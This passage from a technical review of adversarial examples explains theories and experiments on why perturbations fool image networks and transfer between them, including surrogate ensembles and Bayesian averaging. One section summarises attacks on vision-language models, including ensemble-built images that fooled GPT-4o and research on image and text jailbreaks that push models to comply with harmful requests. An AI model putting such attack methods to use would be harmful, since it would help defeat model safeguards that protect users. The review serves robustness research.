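Here the direction $u$ does reflect the task. Frei and colleagues show that the sign of $u\cdot x$ alone classifies almost every new input correctly. With 100 tight, orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions, the cluster centres are 141 apart, but moving an input by just over 10 along $u$ flips its classification under this linear rule. The rule is therefore a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, and a new network could plausibly learn the task from perturbations along $u$.

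The network doesn't have to use that feature, however. A robust alternative with one hidden unit for each cluster also classifies the data accurately, and changing its output takes a perturbation longer than $\sqrt d/8$. The data determine which direction is dangerous, but the network relies on that direction because of gradient training's bias toward small weights. The vulnerability in this case therefore can't be attributed to the data or the model alone.

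The theorem's assumptions are far from realistic for photographs. At the largest cluster spread the theorem allows, even two exactly orthogonal clusters satisfy its conditions only when each input has more than about 1.4 million values. Tighter clusters reduce that number, but real image classes also overlap, differ in size and share visual patterns.

### Dense mixtures

Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Feature Purification*, follow the hidden units during training instead of analysing only the limit. Each input in their data combines a few of $d$ orthogonal patterns, possibly with added noise. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' strengths. A robust network could have units that each respond to one pattern and ignore weak signals.

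Ordinary gradient descent comes close to this solution but adds a flaw. Each step moves a unit towards whatever correlates with the label on average, and every pattern correlates slightly with the label. A unit that mainly detects one pattern therefore also accumulates a small amount of all the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this accumulation a *dense mixture*.

The dense mixture does little harm on ordinary inputs because they contain few patterns. Suppose there are 10,000 patterns with equal weight in the label, and an input contains 25 of them at strengths of +0.2 or −0.2, which gives it length 1. The dense mixture points along the unit vector that contains 0.01 of every pattern, and the input's component along this vector is typically about 0.01. A perturbation of length 0.1 along the same vector has a component of 0.1, ten times as large, although it changes the strength of each pattern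 by just 0.001. Many units contain the same mixture, so their responses add up.

Under these assumptions, Allen-Zhu and Li prove that the trained network is almost perfectly accurate on ordinary inputs and almost always wrong on perturbed ones. The perturbation in the proof is a weighted sum of all the patterns and doesn't depend on the trained network, so it transfers between seeds. The result holds even with unlimited training data and weight decay, so overfitting can't be the cause, unlike in the random-label experiments of Vardi and colleagues. Further training on perturbed inputs removes the mixtures while leaving most of each unit's weights unchanged.

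Two of the assumptions rule out the chance directions that Melamed and colleagues describe. The initial weights are extremely small, and the patterns span the whole input space, so the data vary in every direction. The two theories therefore apply under different conditions and don't contradict each other. A practical network could fall between them, with dense mixtures in directions where the data vary and weights left over from initialisation in directions where the data hardly vary.

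Allen-Zhu and Li also measured the hidden weights of the convolutional networks AlexNet and ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10. After training, the weights had little correlation with their initial values, but subsequent adversarial training changed them only slightly. Allen-Zhu and Li give 0.2 as an example of a low correlation. At that value, if training adds a change orthogonal to the initial weights, the initial weights make up 4% of the squared length of the final ones. This also suggests that initialisation has a small direct role in practical networks. The theorem is less realistic because it requires orthogonal patterns, a linear labelling rule and biases that follow a schedule set by hand.

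### Perturbations computed from the infinite-width limit

None of these theorems isolates the contribution of architecture. The theory of the *neural tangent kernel* does so more directly, by describing networks whose layers become infinitely wide. With suitable initial weights and a small learning rate, each weight then moves so little that the output is a linear function of the weights throughout training. The kernel

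$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_w f(x)\cdot\nabla_w f(x')$$

measures how strongly a training step on $x'$ changes the output at $x$. In the limit, the architecture and its initial scaling determine $\Theta$, and it stays constant during training. After long training with squared loss on inputs $X$ with labels $Y$, the average output over all seeds is

$$\bar f(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}\,Y.$$

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, apply the fast gradient sign method to this formula. The attacker needs the architecture and the training data but no trained network. The formula combines the two through matrix products, so the perturbation's direction does not split naturally into a sum of an architecture part and a data part. The same was true of the linear model behind the neural anisotropy directions.

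The seed disappears from this formula because it describes an average. A single infinitely wide network still differs from the average by a random function,

$$f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta(X,X)^{-1}f_0(X),$$

where $f_0$ is its output before training. This difference is zero on the training inputs but usually not elsewhere.

The slope in the directions that Melamed and colleagues found comes entirely from this random part. For a fully connected network without biases, the kernel depends on $x$ only through its length and its inner products with the training inputs. A small step from a point in the data subspace, orthogonal to that subspace, changes neither to first order, so $\bar f$ has no slope in that direction. Any slope there must come from $f_0$, and making the network wider doesn't remove it. Subtracting the initial output does, as does averaging many networks, which is also how gradients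 can cancel in Bayesian ensembles.

Tsilivis and Kempe trained two-layer networks with 1,000 or 10,000 hidden units on MNIST and on the cars and planes from CIFAR-10, using three seeds and subtracting the initial output. The kernel's gradients closely matched those of the networks throughout training. With budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, perturbations computed from the kernel reduced accuracy about as much as those computed from the networks themselves, and eventually reduced it to 0%. Networks with different seeds also had almost identical gradients.

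In this setting, architecture and data determine nearly the whole adversarial direction, whereas in the ResNet18 networks of He and colleagues, most of a perturbation seemed to be training noise. Subtracting the initial output may explain some of the difference, but the networks here were also trained in a regime chosen to keep them close to the kernel's predictions.

The kernel also provides another way to split a perturbation. If $v_i$ and $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of $\Theta(X,X)$, the average output is a sum of features

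$$f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)\,v_i\,v_i^{\top}Y,$$

and the loss gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of these features. Features with large eigenvalues, which the network learns first, tended to be robust. Many later ones still predicted the label but were easy to reverse. The leading features looked similar for seven kernels, five fully connected and two convolutional, which suggests that the data mattered more than the architecture. These were shallow networks, however, and the comparison included no transformers.

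On MNIST, Tsilivis and Kempe discarded the non-robust features but could not get useful accuracy from the remaining ones without losing robustness. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for their sparse patterns, no classifier built on the tangent kernel can withstand perturbations that an adversarially trained network resists. Some of the vulnerability in the infinite-width limit therefore comes from keeping the kernel fixed, regardless of the random seed.

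In practical networks, the kernel changes during training. When Tsilivis and Kempe trained a six-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10, its kernel changed direction rapidly at first and kept growing later in training. Such a kernel depends on the data as well as the architecture, and it may differ between seeds. We therefore can't assume that the close agreement between seeds in their two-layer experiments holds for a ResNet.

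## What remains after averaging over many models

If training noise makes up most of an adversarial direction, averaging many networks should cancel most of it and make the combined classifier much harder to fool. Measurements by He and colleagues imply that the part of a ResNet18 perturbation shared by retrained copies is 37% as long as the full perturbation. If gradients behave the same way, the gradient of a large ensemble is 37% as long as that of one network, and to first order an attacker needs roughly 2.7 times the budget to change the label. Attacking an ensemble with a budget of 0.03 should then work about as well as attacking one network with a budget of 0.011, which would fool that network on roughly 40% of images.

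When He and colleagues attacked nine averaged copies with a budget of 0.03, the attack succeeded on 61.9% of images, compared with 68.3% for a single network. Averaging seems to protect much less than the calculation predicts. One likely reason is that the calculation describes only the first step of the attack, and later steps can find directions on which the copies agree more.

The early MNIST test by Goodfellow and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Under attack, their ensemble of twelve networks had an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for a single maxout network, though the perturbations were probably too large to reveal a moderate benefit from the ensemble.

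Since independently trained copies still share weaknesses, a defender can try to train models that share fewer. DVERGE (Huanrui Yang and colleagues, 2020) perturbs an image so that one member of an ensemble responds as if the image showed something else, then trains the other members to give the perturbed image its original label. This makes a perturbation less likely to transfer from one member to another. An attacker who can inspect every member can still look for a perturbation that exploits several different weaknesses at once, so the method doesn't make the whole ensemble robust.

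### Cancelling gradients in Bayesian networks

A *Bayesian neural network* also averages over many models. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it on the training data to get a *posterior*, which favours weights that fit the data. Its prediction is the average output of networks drawn from the posterior.

Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, proved that in a certain limit the loss gradients of these networks cancel at almost every input $x$ from the data distribution $D$:

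$$\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x,w)\big]=0.$$

The proof resembles the argument about leftover weights, except that the data lie on a smooth surface that may be curved. With unlimited data and enough hidden units, every fully trained network has zero loss everywhere on this surface. The loss doesn't change along the surface, so any gradient must be perpendicular to it. For each network with a perpendicular gradient $v$, there is another with the same outputs on the surface but the gradient $-v$. Both fit the data equally well, so if the prior gives them equal probability, they have the same posterior weight and their gradients cancel in the average.

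This outline shows that an opposite network exists, but exact cancellation also requires the opposites to be equally common among all possible weights. Assuming zero loss also makes the averaging unnecessary. Cross-entropy is never negative, so wherever it is exactly zero it is at its minimum, and its gradient is zero in every direction. In that strict limit, a gradient attack would have nothing to follow even on a single network, although the network's decision boundary could still be close. The cancellation argument is more useful for the network's output, which can change steeply off the surface even where the loss is zero.

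Carbone and colleagues acknowledge that no practical network reaches the limit and that there is no rigorous way to tell how close one is. The theorem also assumes a uniform prior and the true posterior, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural network. They don't expect every kind of averaging to help. For example, retraining on random resamples of the data mainly adds variation along the surface, which can't cancel perpendicular gradients.

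Even if all these conditions held approximately, averaging would remove only what differs between networks. Networks that fit the data well should tend to share the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described, so averaging would keep those features.

### A failed replication

Carbone and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They sampled from the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which is slow but exact in the long run, and with variational inference, a faster approximation. The average gradient shrank towards zero as they added samples, and was close to it with 100. The HMC network correctly classified 97.0% of 500 MNIST images under a PGD attack with an L-infinity budget of 0.1.

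As a control, Carbone and colleagues also moved every pixel by the full budget in a random direction, which reduced the same network's accuracy to 85.0%. This random noise did more harm than the PGD attack, so PGD had failed to find perturbations that certainly exist. Carbone and colleagues took this as evidence that vanishing gradients protect the network, but it also shows that the network was less robust than the PGD result suggested. A follow-up, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), reported that Bayesian networks were also more robust than ordinary networks to attacks that don't use gradients.

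Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, examined the published code and found errors that weakened the attacks. The code averaged the gradients of the separate networks' losses, when it should have used the gradient of the averaged prediction's loss. Very large raw scores also caused numerical overflow, which set many gradients to zero. Finally, the code applied softmax, which turns raw scores into probabilities, twice. If a ten-class network is certain of one class, a second softmax lowers that class's probability from 1 to 0.23, which distorts the loss the attack uses.

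After correcting these errors, Feng and colleagues obtained very different accuracies on MNIST:

| Sampling method | Unaltered images | One-step attack, as reported | One-step attack, corrected | PGD, as reported | PGD, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 95.9% | 96.0% | 11.6% | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | 97.4% | 93.6% | 51.5% | 93.8% | 0.1% |

They also trained new networks with four Bayesian methods and compared them with ordinary ones. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, PGD reduced accuracy to 0.6% for a convolutional network trained with HMC and 1.1% for one trained ordinarily. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, Bayesian versions of ResNet-18 kept 4.2% to 5.3% accuracy, compared with 4.7% for the ordinary version. The differences were not significant at these budgets or at smaller ones.

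Feng and colleagues don't dispute the theorem. Their results suggest that networks in practical posteriors share enough adversarial directions for an attack on their average to succeed. Each step of the attack used only ten sampled networks, while the final prediction averaged 100, so the perturbations can't have depended on a few particular samples. However, samples from one posterior may be more alike than networks retrained from scratch, in which case the experiment would underestimate averaging's ability to remove noise.

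Bayesian averaging might still help detect attacks. Even when the average prediction is wrong, the sampled networks may disagree, and the classifier could treat that disagreement as uncertainty and reject the input. Feng and colleagues mixed equal numbers of unaltered and perturbed images and measured accuracy on the remaining images as the classifier rejected more of them. Random rejection would average about 50% accuracy across all rejection rates. Against an attack that also lowered uncertainty, three of the Bayesian methods averaged only 17.5% to 27.3% on MNIST, so they mostly rejected the wrong images. HMC, which should be closest to the true posterior, averaged 60.2% on MNIST but only 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST. Disagreement between the networks is therefore a weak signal at best.

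### Why attackers use many surrogates

Attackers who can't see the target network compute perturbations on *surrogates*, other networks that stand in for it. Averaging over surrogates helps them because it removes details that the target lacks and keeps those it shares with the surrogates. This is also why averaging is less effective as a defence than hoped.

Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, treat the target as a random draw from a population of trained networks. If $f_\theta$ is a network with weights $\theta$, an ideal perturbed input $x^*$ within the budget has the highest average loss over this population. They define the *transferability error* of another perturbed input $x'$ as the amount by which it falls short:

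$$\mathrm{TE}(x')=\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(f_\theta(x^*),y)\big]-\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(f_\theta(x'),y)\big].$$

With squared loss, the second term splits in the same way as bias and variance in statistics. Writing $\bar f$ for the average output,

$$\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[(f_\theta(x')-y)^2\big]=\underbrace{(\bar f(x')-y)^2}_{\text{vulnerability}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\,f_\theta(x')}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

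The transferability error falls when surrogates are individually more effective or differ more from one another, so Yao and colleagues conclude that attackers should choose surrogates with both qualities. They note that it isn't feasible to maximise both at once.

The formula is correct, but a perturbation that causes higher loss doesn't necessarily fool more networks. Suppose the true label is +1 and a perturbation makes every network in the population output −0.5. The vulnerability is 2.25, the diversity is zero, and the perturbation fools every network. A second perturbation makes half of the networks output −2 and leaves the other half at +1. The average output is still −0.5, so the vulnerability is still 2.25, but the diversity rises to 2.25. Measured by loss, the second perturbation transfers better, even though it fools only half of the networks.

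The diversity in the formula also describes how much the whole population of models disagrees about one perturbed input, not how varied an attacker's surrogates are. Varied surrogates probably help simply because they share fewer peculiarities for the attack to exploit.

A separate bound covers the number of surrogates. The transferability error is at most twice the largest gap between the average loss over the surrogates and over the population. That gap depends partly on how easily the surrogates' losses can fit random patterns, which for $N$ fully connected networks with $l$ layers is at most

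$$\frac{\big(\sqrt{2l\log 2}+1\big)\,B\,T}{\sqrt N},$$

where $B$ limits the size of the input and $T$ is a product of the layers' weight sizes. Quadrupling the number of surrogates halves this term, and smaller weights also reduce it. Yao and colleagues report that experiments with 54 models support their recommendations: more surrogates, more varied surrogates and, where surrogates overfit, simpler ones.

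### How success grows with the number of surrogates

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, measured the effect of using up to 64 surrogates. They took pretrained networks from more than 20 families, including convolutional networks and transformers, and tested seven others as targets. The attacks were targeted at one of five classes, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, on 100 images. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of surrogates $T$:

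$$\text{success rate}=\alpha\log T+C.$$

Each doubling therefore adds about the same number of percentage points. The slope $\alpha$ depends on the target's architecture, while $C$ also varies with the class and the attack settings. The relationship can hold only over a limited range because success rates cannot exceed 100%.

Liu and colleagues also proved that, for surrogates drawn independently from one population, the average loss approaches its best possible value at a rate of $1/T$. They caution that their pretrained networks don't meet this assumption, so the theorem doesn't explain the logarithmic trend.

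Training noise alone probably couldn't produce such steady growth. On the assumptions used earlier for He and colleagues' results, averaging 32 retrained copies of one architecture would leave a perturbation that is 17% noise by squared length, and 64 copies would reduce this only to 9%, so most of the benefit would come from the first few dozen copies. Liu and colleagues' surrogates also differed in architecture and training data, which gave the attack much more variation to average out, but their experiment can't separate the effects of training noise, architecture and data.

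In a partial comparison, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, 2025) trained ten copies of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and computed perturbations on one, three, five or seven of them. The number of models used made no clear difference to transfer. This is consistent with architecture being the main source of the larger study's gains, but He and colleagues did find that averaging over seeds improved transfer. Gupta and colleagues used much larger budgets, which could hide the effect, and made each perturbation work on 20 images at once, which may already remove some network-specific detail.

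When Liu and colleagues simply averaged the gradients of up to 30 surrogate networks, the average shrank almost to zero and the attack stalled. They suspect that the gradients of normally trained networks point in largely random directions. Their basic attack rescales the gradient and uses only its signs, so a small average needn't be harmful by itself, but when the gradients nearly cancel, what remains may be mostly noise. Methods that look for directions the networks have in common avoided this problem, so the surrogates did share some adversarial directions.

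Perturbations from large ensembles also affected models that accept both images and text. Liu and colleagues used a group of CLIP image encoders as surrogates and report success rates above 90% on GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, two commercial models of the time, and above 80% on others. A perturbation counted as a success if the model described an object that wasn't there, unless the evaluating model judged the image to be badly distorted.

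### Images that fail to transfer between vision-language models

Other attacks on vision-language models have transferred poorly. Two 2024 studies, by Schaeffer and colleagues and by Rando and colleagues, tested image *jailbreaks*, which are images that make a model comply with harmful requests. These worked on the models the researchers attacked but hardly ever on others, even when the researchers used eight surrogates. Text jailbreaks, by contrast, often transfer. Gupta and colleagues set out to explain the two studies' findings.

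Gupta and colleagues attribute this to where the perturbation enters the model. Suppose a network computes a representation $\phi(x)$ and then an output $w\cdot\phi(x)$. A second network computes the same function in rotated coordinates, with representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^\top w$. Any change to the input has the same effect on both. But adding a vector $\delta$ to the representation changes the first output by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $\delta$ points along $w$, the most damaging direction for the first network, the ratio of the two effects is

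$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\lVert w\rVert^2},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between $w$ and $Qw$. For a random rotation in $H$ dimensions, its average size is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$. With $H=4{,}096$ that is 0.012, so the second network's output changes by about 1% as much, and half the time in the harmless direction. Random leftover weights in unused input dimensions fail to transfer for the same geometric reason.

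This explains why changes to a representation should fail to transfer, but not why changes to the input transfer between real networks. The model is based on the assumption that both networks compute the same function, which isn't true of retrained networks, especially away from the data.

In the experiment with ten ResNet18 copies, which is closer to practice, perturbations added to the pixels fooled new copies almost as often as the copies used in the attack. Perturbations added to a hidden layer fooled the attacked copies just as often but new ones much less often, and allowing larger perturbations didn't help them transfer. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the copies' representations have diverged less there.

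Language models gave a similar result. Perturbations of a model's internal word vectors rarely transferred between independently developed models, even when the vectors had the same number of dimensions. They did transfer between 13 versions of one Llama model that had each been trained further in a different way. The average cosine similarity between representations was above 0.9 between these versions and below 0.05 between independent models.

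Gupta and colleagues treat text as the input to a vision-language model and images as changes to the representation. In the models they studied, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors and a *projector* converts these for a language model, which writes the reply. They computed text jailbreaks on pairs of models and tested them on 14 others. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the language models came from the same family, but sharing an image encoder made little difference. Image perturbations also transferred when the researchers added them after the projector and optimised them for the language model alone.

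Which category images belong in is debatable, since pixels are as much an input to these systems as to an ordinary classifier. A simpler account is that the models respond differently to small changes in pixels. The evidence about alignment is also inconsistent. Gupta and colleagues found that no two models had similar representations of images just after the projector, yet perturbations made there transferred. They suggest that the language models are similar enough to make up for this difference.

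Their explanation must also account for Liu and colleagues' success against commercial models. The two kinds of attack have different aims. Making a model misidentify an object requires changing visual features that many image encoders probably share, while an image jailbreak has to control the language model's reply through a projector that differs between systems. Pixel perturbations may therefore transfer when they change what the model recognises, but not when they depend on how the projector passes image information to the language model.

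### Recognisable shapes in averaged perturbations

To a person, a single network's perturbation usually looks like noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, averaged perturbations over 270 ImageNet networks with a wide range of architectures. They also attacked ten slightly noised copies of each image. If $V_i$ is the perturbation from network $i$ and $N_{ij}$ is the added noise, the result is an average of 2,700 perturbations:

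$$V(x)=\frac{1}{2700}\sum_{i=1}^{270}\sum_{j=1}^{10}V_i(x+N_{ij}).$$

For untargeted attacks, the averaged perturbation showed the outline of the object in the photograph, often with light and dark reversed. Menn and colleagues call this *masking*, because adding the perturbation lowers the contrast of features that identify the object. For example, subtracting a frog-shaped pattern from a photograph of a frog makes the frog less distinct.

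They tested whether people could recognise enlarged versions of these patterns without seeing the photographs. The 200 perturbations came from images in 20 classes, and twelve people labelled each group of 50. After dropping the highest and lowest scores in each group, average accuracy was 80.7%, compared with 5% for guessing. VGG-16, which was not among the 270 networks, correctly classified 56.0% of the averaged perturbations but only 5.5% of those from a single ResNet-50.

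The averaged perturbations were also much more effective. When every pixel was changed by 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale, the single network's perturbations reduced the average accuracy of four test networks from 81.8% to 63.3%, even though that network was one of the four. The averaged perturbations reduced it to 13.2%, although none of the test networks had contributed to them. Restricting the averaged perturbations to the object left accuracy at 32% to 37%, depending on the attack, while restricting them to the background left it at 61% to 69%, despite the background's larger area.

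Attacking noised copies of an image could have created the shapes by smoothing the gradients, so Menn and colleagues repeated the analysis without noise. The outlines were fainter but still visible, and perturbations of the object remained more effective than those of the background. Averaging also made the perturbations from different attack methods more similar, raising their cosine similarity on the object from 0.13–0.31 for a single network to 0.40–0.58 for the noise-free average.

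It's less clear that the outlines come from learned features. Image networks respond strongly to edges, so their gradients might trace the object's outline regardless of what they had learned about its class. Averaging perturbations from untrained networks with the same architectures would test this. If recognisable outlines appeared there too, the architecture and the image would be enough to explain them.

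Targeted attacks gave subtler results. Averaging made a hen's crest larger and redder when the target was a cock, and made a Siamese cat's stripes more pronounced when the target was a tiger. Menn and colleagues chose closely related classes because there are many ways to turn a car into a snake, so different networks change different parts of the picture and the changes cancel when averaged. This may also explain why Liu and colleagues' averaged gradients vanished, since their attacks aimed at a few fixed classes regardless of what the image showed.

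Menn and colleagues suggest that recognisable features also help explain why networks can learn from perturbed images whose labels look wrong. This would be the robust feature leakage that Goh described, but such leakage can't explain the result with next-class labels.

### Effects on human judgement

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues tested whether a faint perturbation can mislead people, which is different from people recognising an object in an enlarged one. They computed targeted perturbations on an ensemble of networks, each with an added layer that imitated the retina. According to Menn and colleagues, the perturbations lowered people's classification accuracy by about 10% when the images appeared for only 60 to 70 milliseconds. To check whether the perturbations just made the pictures harder to see, Elsayed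 and colleagues also tried adding them upside down, which kept their strength but misaligned them with the image. The flipped perturbations lowered accuracy less.

Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time pressure in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two versions of a photograph, each perturbed towards a different class, and asked which looked more like one of those classes, such as a cat. Both versions were perturbed, so a general loss of quality couldn't explain a preference. People's choices matched the networks' more often than the 50% expected by chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

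The effect was small, and people were making a forced choice between nearly identical pictures, not mistaking one object for another. Still, a quirk of one training run is very unlikely to have produced the effect. Veerabadran and colleagues think statistical patterns in natural images are a more likely cause than details of the networks' architecture.

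## Whether adversarial examples are artefacts of model geometry

Perturbations that fool many architectures, and even slightly sway people, can't depend mainly on one training run. They could still be artefacts of geometry if all the networks share that geometry. Some geometric explanations concern the decision boundary in input space, while others concern how a network arranges features in its hidden layers. Whether either kind fits the evidence on transfer depends on whether the geometry comes from the random seed, the particular training images or patterns that hold for the whole task.

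### Tilted decision boundaries

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) first objected to the linear explanation given by Goodfellow and colleagues, who had pointed out that the effect of many small pixel changes on a linear model's output grows with the number of pixels. Tanay and Griffin argued that the output itself grows at the same rate, so the effect relative to the output stays the same. They enlarged MNIST digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s. At both sizes the error rate was 2.7%, and the perturbations needed to fool the classifier were equally visible.

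They also built two classes of images for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier doesn't use the left half, so the only way to move an image to the classifier's boundary is to turn the right half grey.

Their own explanation is that vulnerability depends on the angle of the boundary. The baseline is the classifier that assigns an image to the class whose average image is nearer. Suppose its boundary is a distance of 1 from each average. Tilting the boundary by an angle $\delta$ about the midpoint between the averages reduces this distance to $\cos\delta$.

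A large tilt needn't reduce accuracy, provided it is along a direction in which the data hardly vary. Let the data be normally distributed, with variance $v$ along the original direction and $v_z$ along the direction of the tilt. Increasing the tilt from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ changes the predicted label for a fraction

$$\frac1\pi\left[\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\Big)-\arctan\!\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\Big)\right]$$

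of inputs. If $v_z$ is a millionth of $v$, going from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the labels, yet it brings the boundary about six times closer to the average image.

Tanay and Griffin suggest that overfitting causes the tilt. They replaced 5% of their half-noise images with pure noise, which no classifier can label reliably. A classifier with regularisation, which penalises large weights, tilted by only 3°. Without regularisation, the classifier tilted by 87° to separate every training image, and a barely visible, noise-like perturbation could then fool it. On the 3s and 7s, weakening the regularisation increased the tilt from 4° to 83°. The last few reductions in regularisation lowered the training error but raised the test error.

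They hypothesised that deep networks are vulnerable for the same reason, but admitted that they didn't know how to regularise such networks effectively. The philosopher Cameron Buckner, in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020), notes that adversarial examples often transfer between networks with different training sets, which is hard to explain by overfitting. Such transfer is a problem for their hypothesis. Their linear classifier has one best solution for a given training set, so retraining it on the same images would reproduce the tilt, but training it on a fresh sample would produce a different tilt.

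A boundary can also tilt for reasons other than overfitting. Melamed and colleagues studied initial weights left over after training, which tilt the boundary at random along directions in which the data don't vary. Tanay and Griffin's classifiers never tilted along those directions, because the data have no variation there to overfit.

Tilting can also improve accuracy. In the earlier example, two classes differ along two directions, with means and standard deviations ten times smaller in the second. If the variation is normal and independent, the nearest-average classifier has an error rate of 15.6%. The best linear classifier is tilted 79° from that one, which lowers the error to 7.9% but brings the boundary five times closer to the class averages. Ilyas and colleagues would describe this classifier as using a non-robust feature. Tanay and Griffin have a separate category for adversarial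 examples that come with such a gain in accuracy. A boundary can therefore tilt because of the seed, the training sample or a real pattern, and we can't identify the cause from the angle alone.

*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along low-variance directions, so that perturbations stay closer to the natural images. Removing the tilt should have this effect whatever caused the tilt.

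### The dimpled manifold

Natural images lie on or near a curved surface, or *manifold*, with far fewer dimensions than the space of possible pixel values. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose that a network's decision boundary runs close to this surface almost everywhere.

Shamir and colleagues picture images as points on a horizontal sheet, some of cats and some of guacamole. Early in training, the decision boundary moves towards the sheet and stays close to it. It then develops shallow dimples, passing just below the cats and just above the guacamole. A cat is far from the nearest guacamole along the sheet, but a very short vertical step takes it across the boundary. They think training favours this arrangement because a steep vertical gradient lets the network fit the labels with only gentle bends in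 the boundary.

They measured the average distance from CIFAR-10 test images to the boundary of a ResNet50 during training. This distance fell rapidly in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, as the two-phase account predicts. They also approximated the image manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and split PGD perturbations into parts along the manifold and perpendicular to it. In their examples, the perpendicular part was almost enough to change the label. The part along the manifold had little effect but looked meaningful. When the attack changed an 8 into a 2, for instance, this part darkened strokes that closed the loops.

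Splitting a perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts is less informative than it looks. The approximate manifold has between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the images, so even a random vector would have only 1% to 10% of its squared length along it. An autoencoder also compresses images by discarding faint, high-frequency detail. If some of that detail predicts the class, the method counts it as off the manifold although it is part of the data. Shamir and colleagues accept something close to this, since they associate the off-manifold directions with non-robust features and call their account and the non-robust features account complementary.

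Their model also offers an explanation of the learning test with swapped labels. Suppose the original images lie at height 0, with the first network's boundary at −1 beneath the cats and +1 above the guacamole. The attack moves the cats to −2, where they receive the label "guacamole", and the guacamole to +2, where it receives the label "cat". A second network is trained on the moved images with these labels. If its boundary also lies 1 away from its training images, the boundary is again at −1 beneath the original cats and +1 above the original guacamole, so the second network labels the original images correctly.

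This depends on the second boundary staying close to the perturbed images. A flat boundary at height 0 would also separate those images perfectly, but the original images would then lie exactly on it. Kumano and colleagues' experiment on random noise is a further problem. Its training images had no visible content, so perturbations that carried only a signal for up or down could not have taught a network where on the sheet each class lies. Yet the network classified real handwritten digits well above chance, though not CIFAR-10 photographs.

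Shamir and colleagues call transfer the main open problem and hope that the shared shape of the image manifold will help explain it. Picturing the manifold as a sheet in three dimensions understates the problem, because a sheet has only one perpendicular direction. Real images have hundreds or thousands of directions perpendicular to the manifold, so something besides its shape has to make two networks respond to the same ones.

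### Distance bounds from dimension and error rate

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*), Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) instead consider the geometry of the data. They trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. One network made no errors on 20 million random test points. Yet an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lie on the data manifold, so an attack can succeed without leaving it.

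The paper then proves a bound that applies to any classifier. If the classifier mislabels a fraction $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The reason is that nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere's area lies close to any equator you choose. Errors gathered around one pole therefore have to extend almost to the equator before they cover even 1% of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a distance of 0.10, and an error rate of one in a million gives 0.21. Reducing errors by a factor of 10,000 only doubles the distance.

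Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million weights, and all came close to the bound. On this dataset, the shape of the data and any appreciable error rate together make a network vulnerable, whatever its architecture. Errors were still avoidable, since a simple network whose units square their inputs learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited training data.

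The bound doesn't apply neatly to images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data, with an average distance of 6.59 to the nearest error. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of 0.7%, but its average distance was only 1.3. A classifier with a similar error rate could be about five times as robust on the same data, so the rest of the vulnerability must come from how the network learned the task.

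The bound also doesn't explain transfer, because it limits the distance to errors but not their direction. Two networks' errors could lie around different poles, in nearly perpendicular directions. The spheres are the same in every direction, so nothing in their distribution could lead both networks to err around the same pole. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, which could at least lead different networks to err in similar directions.

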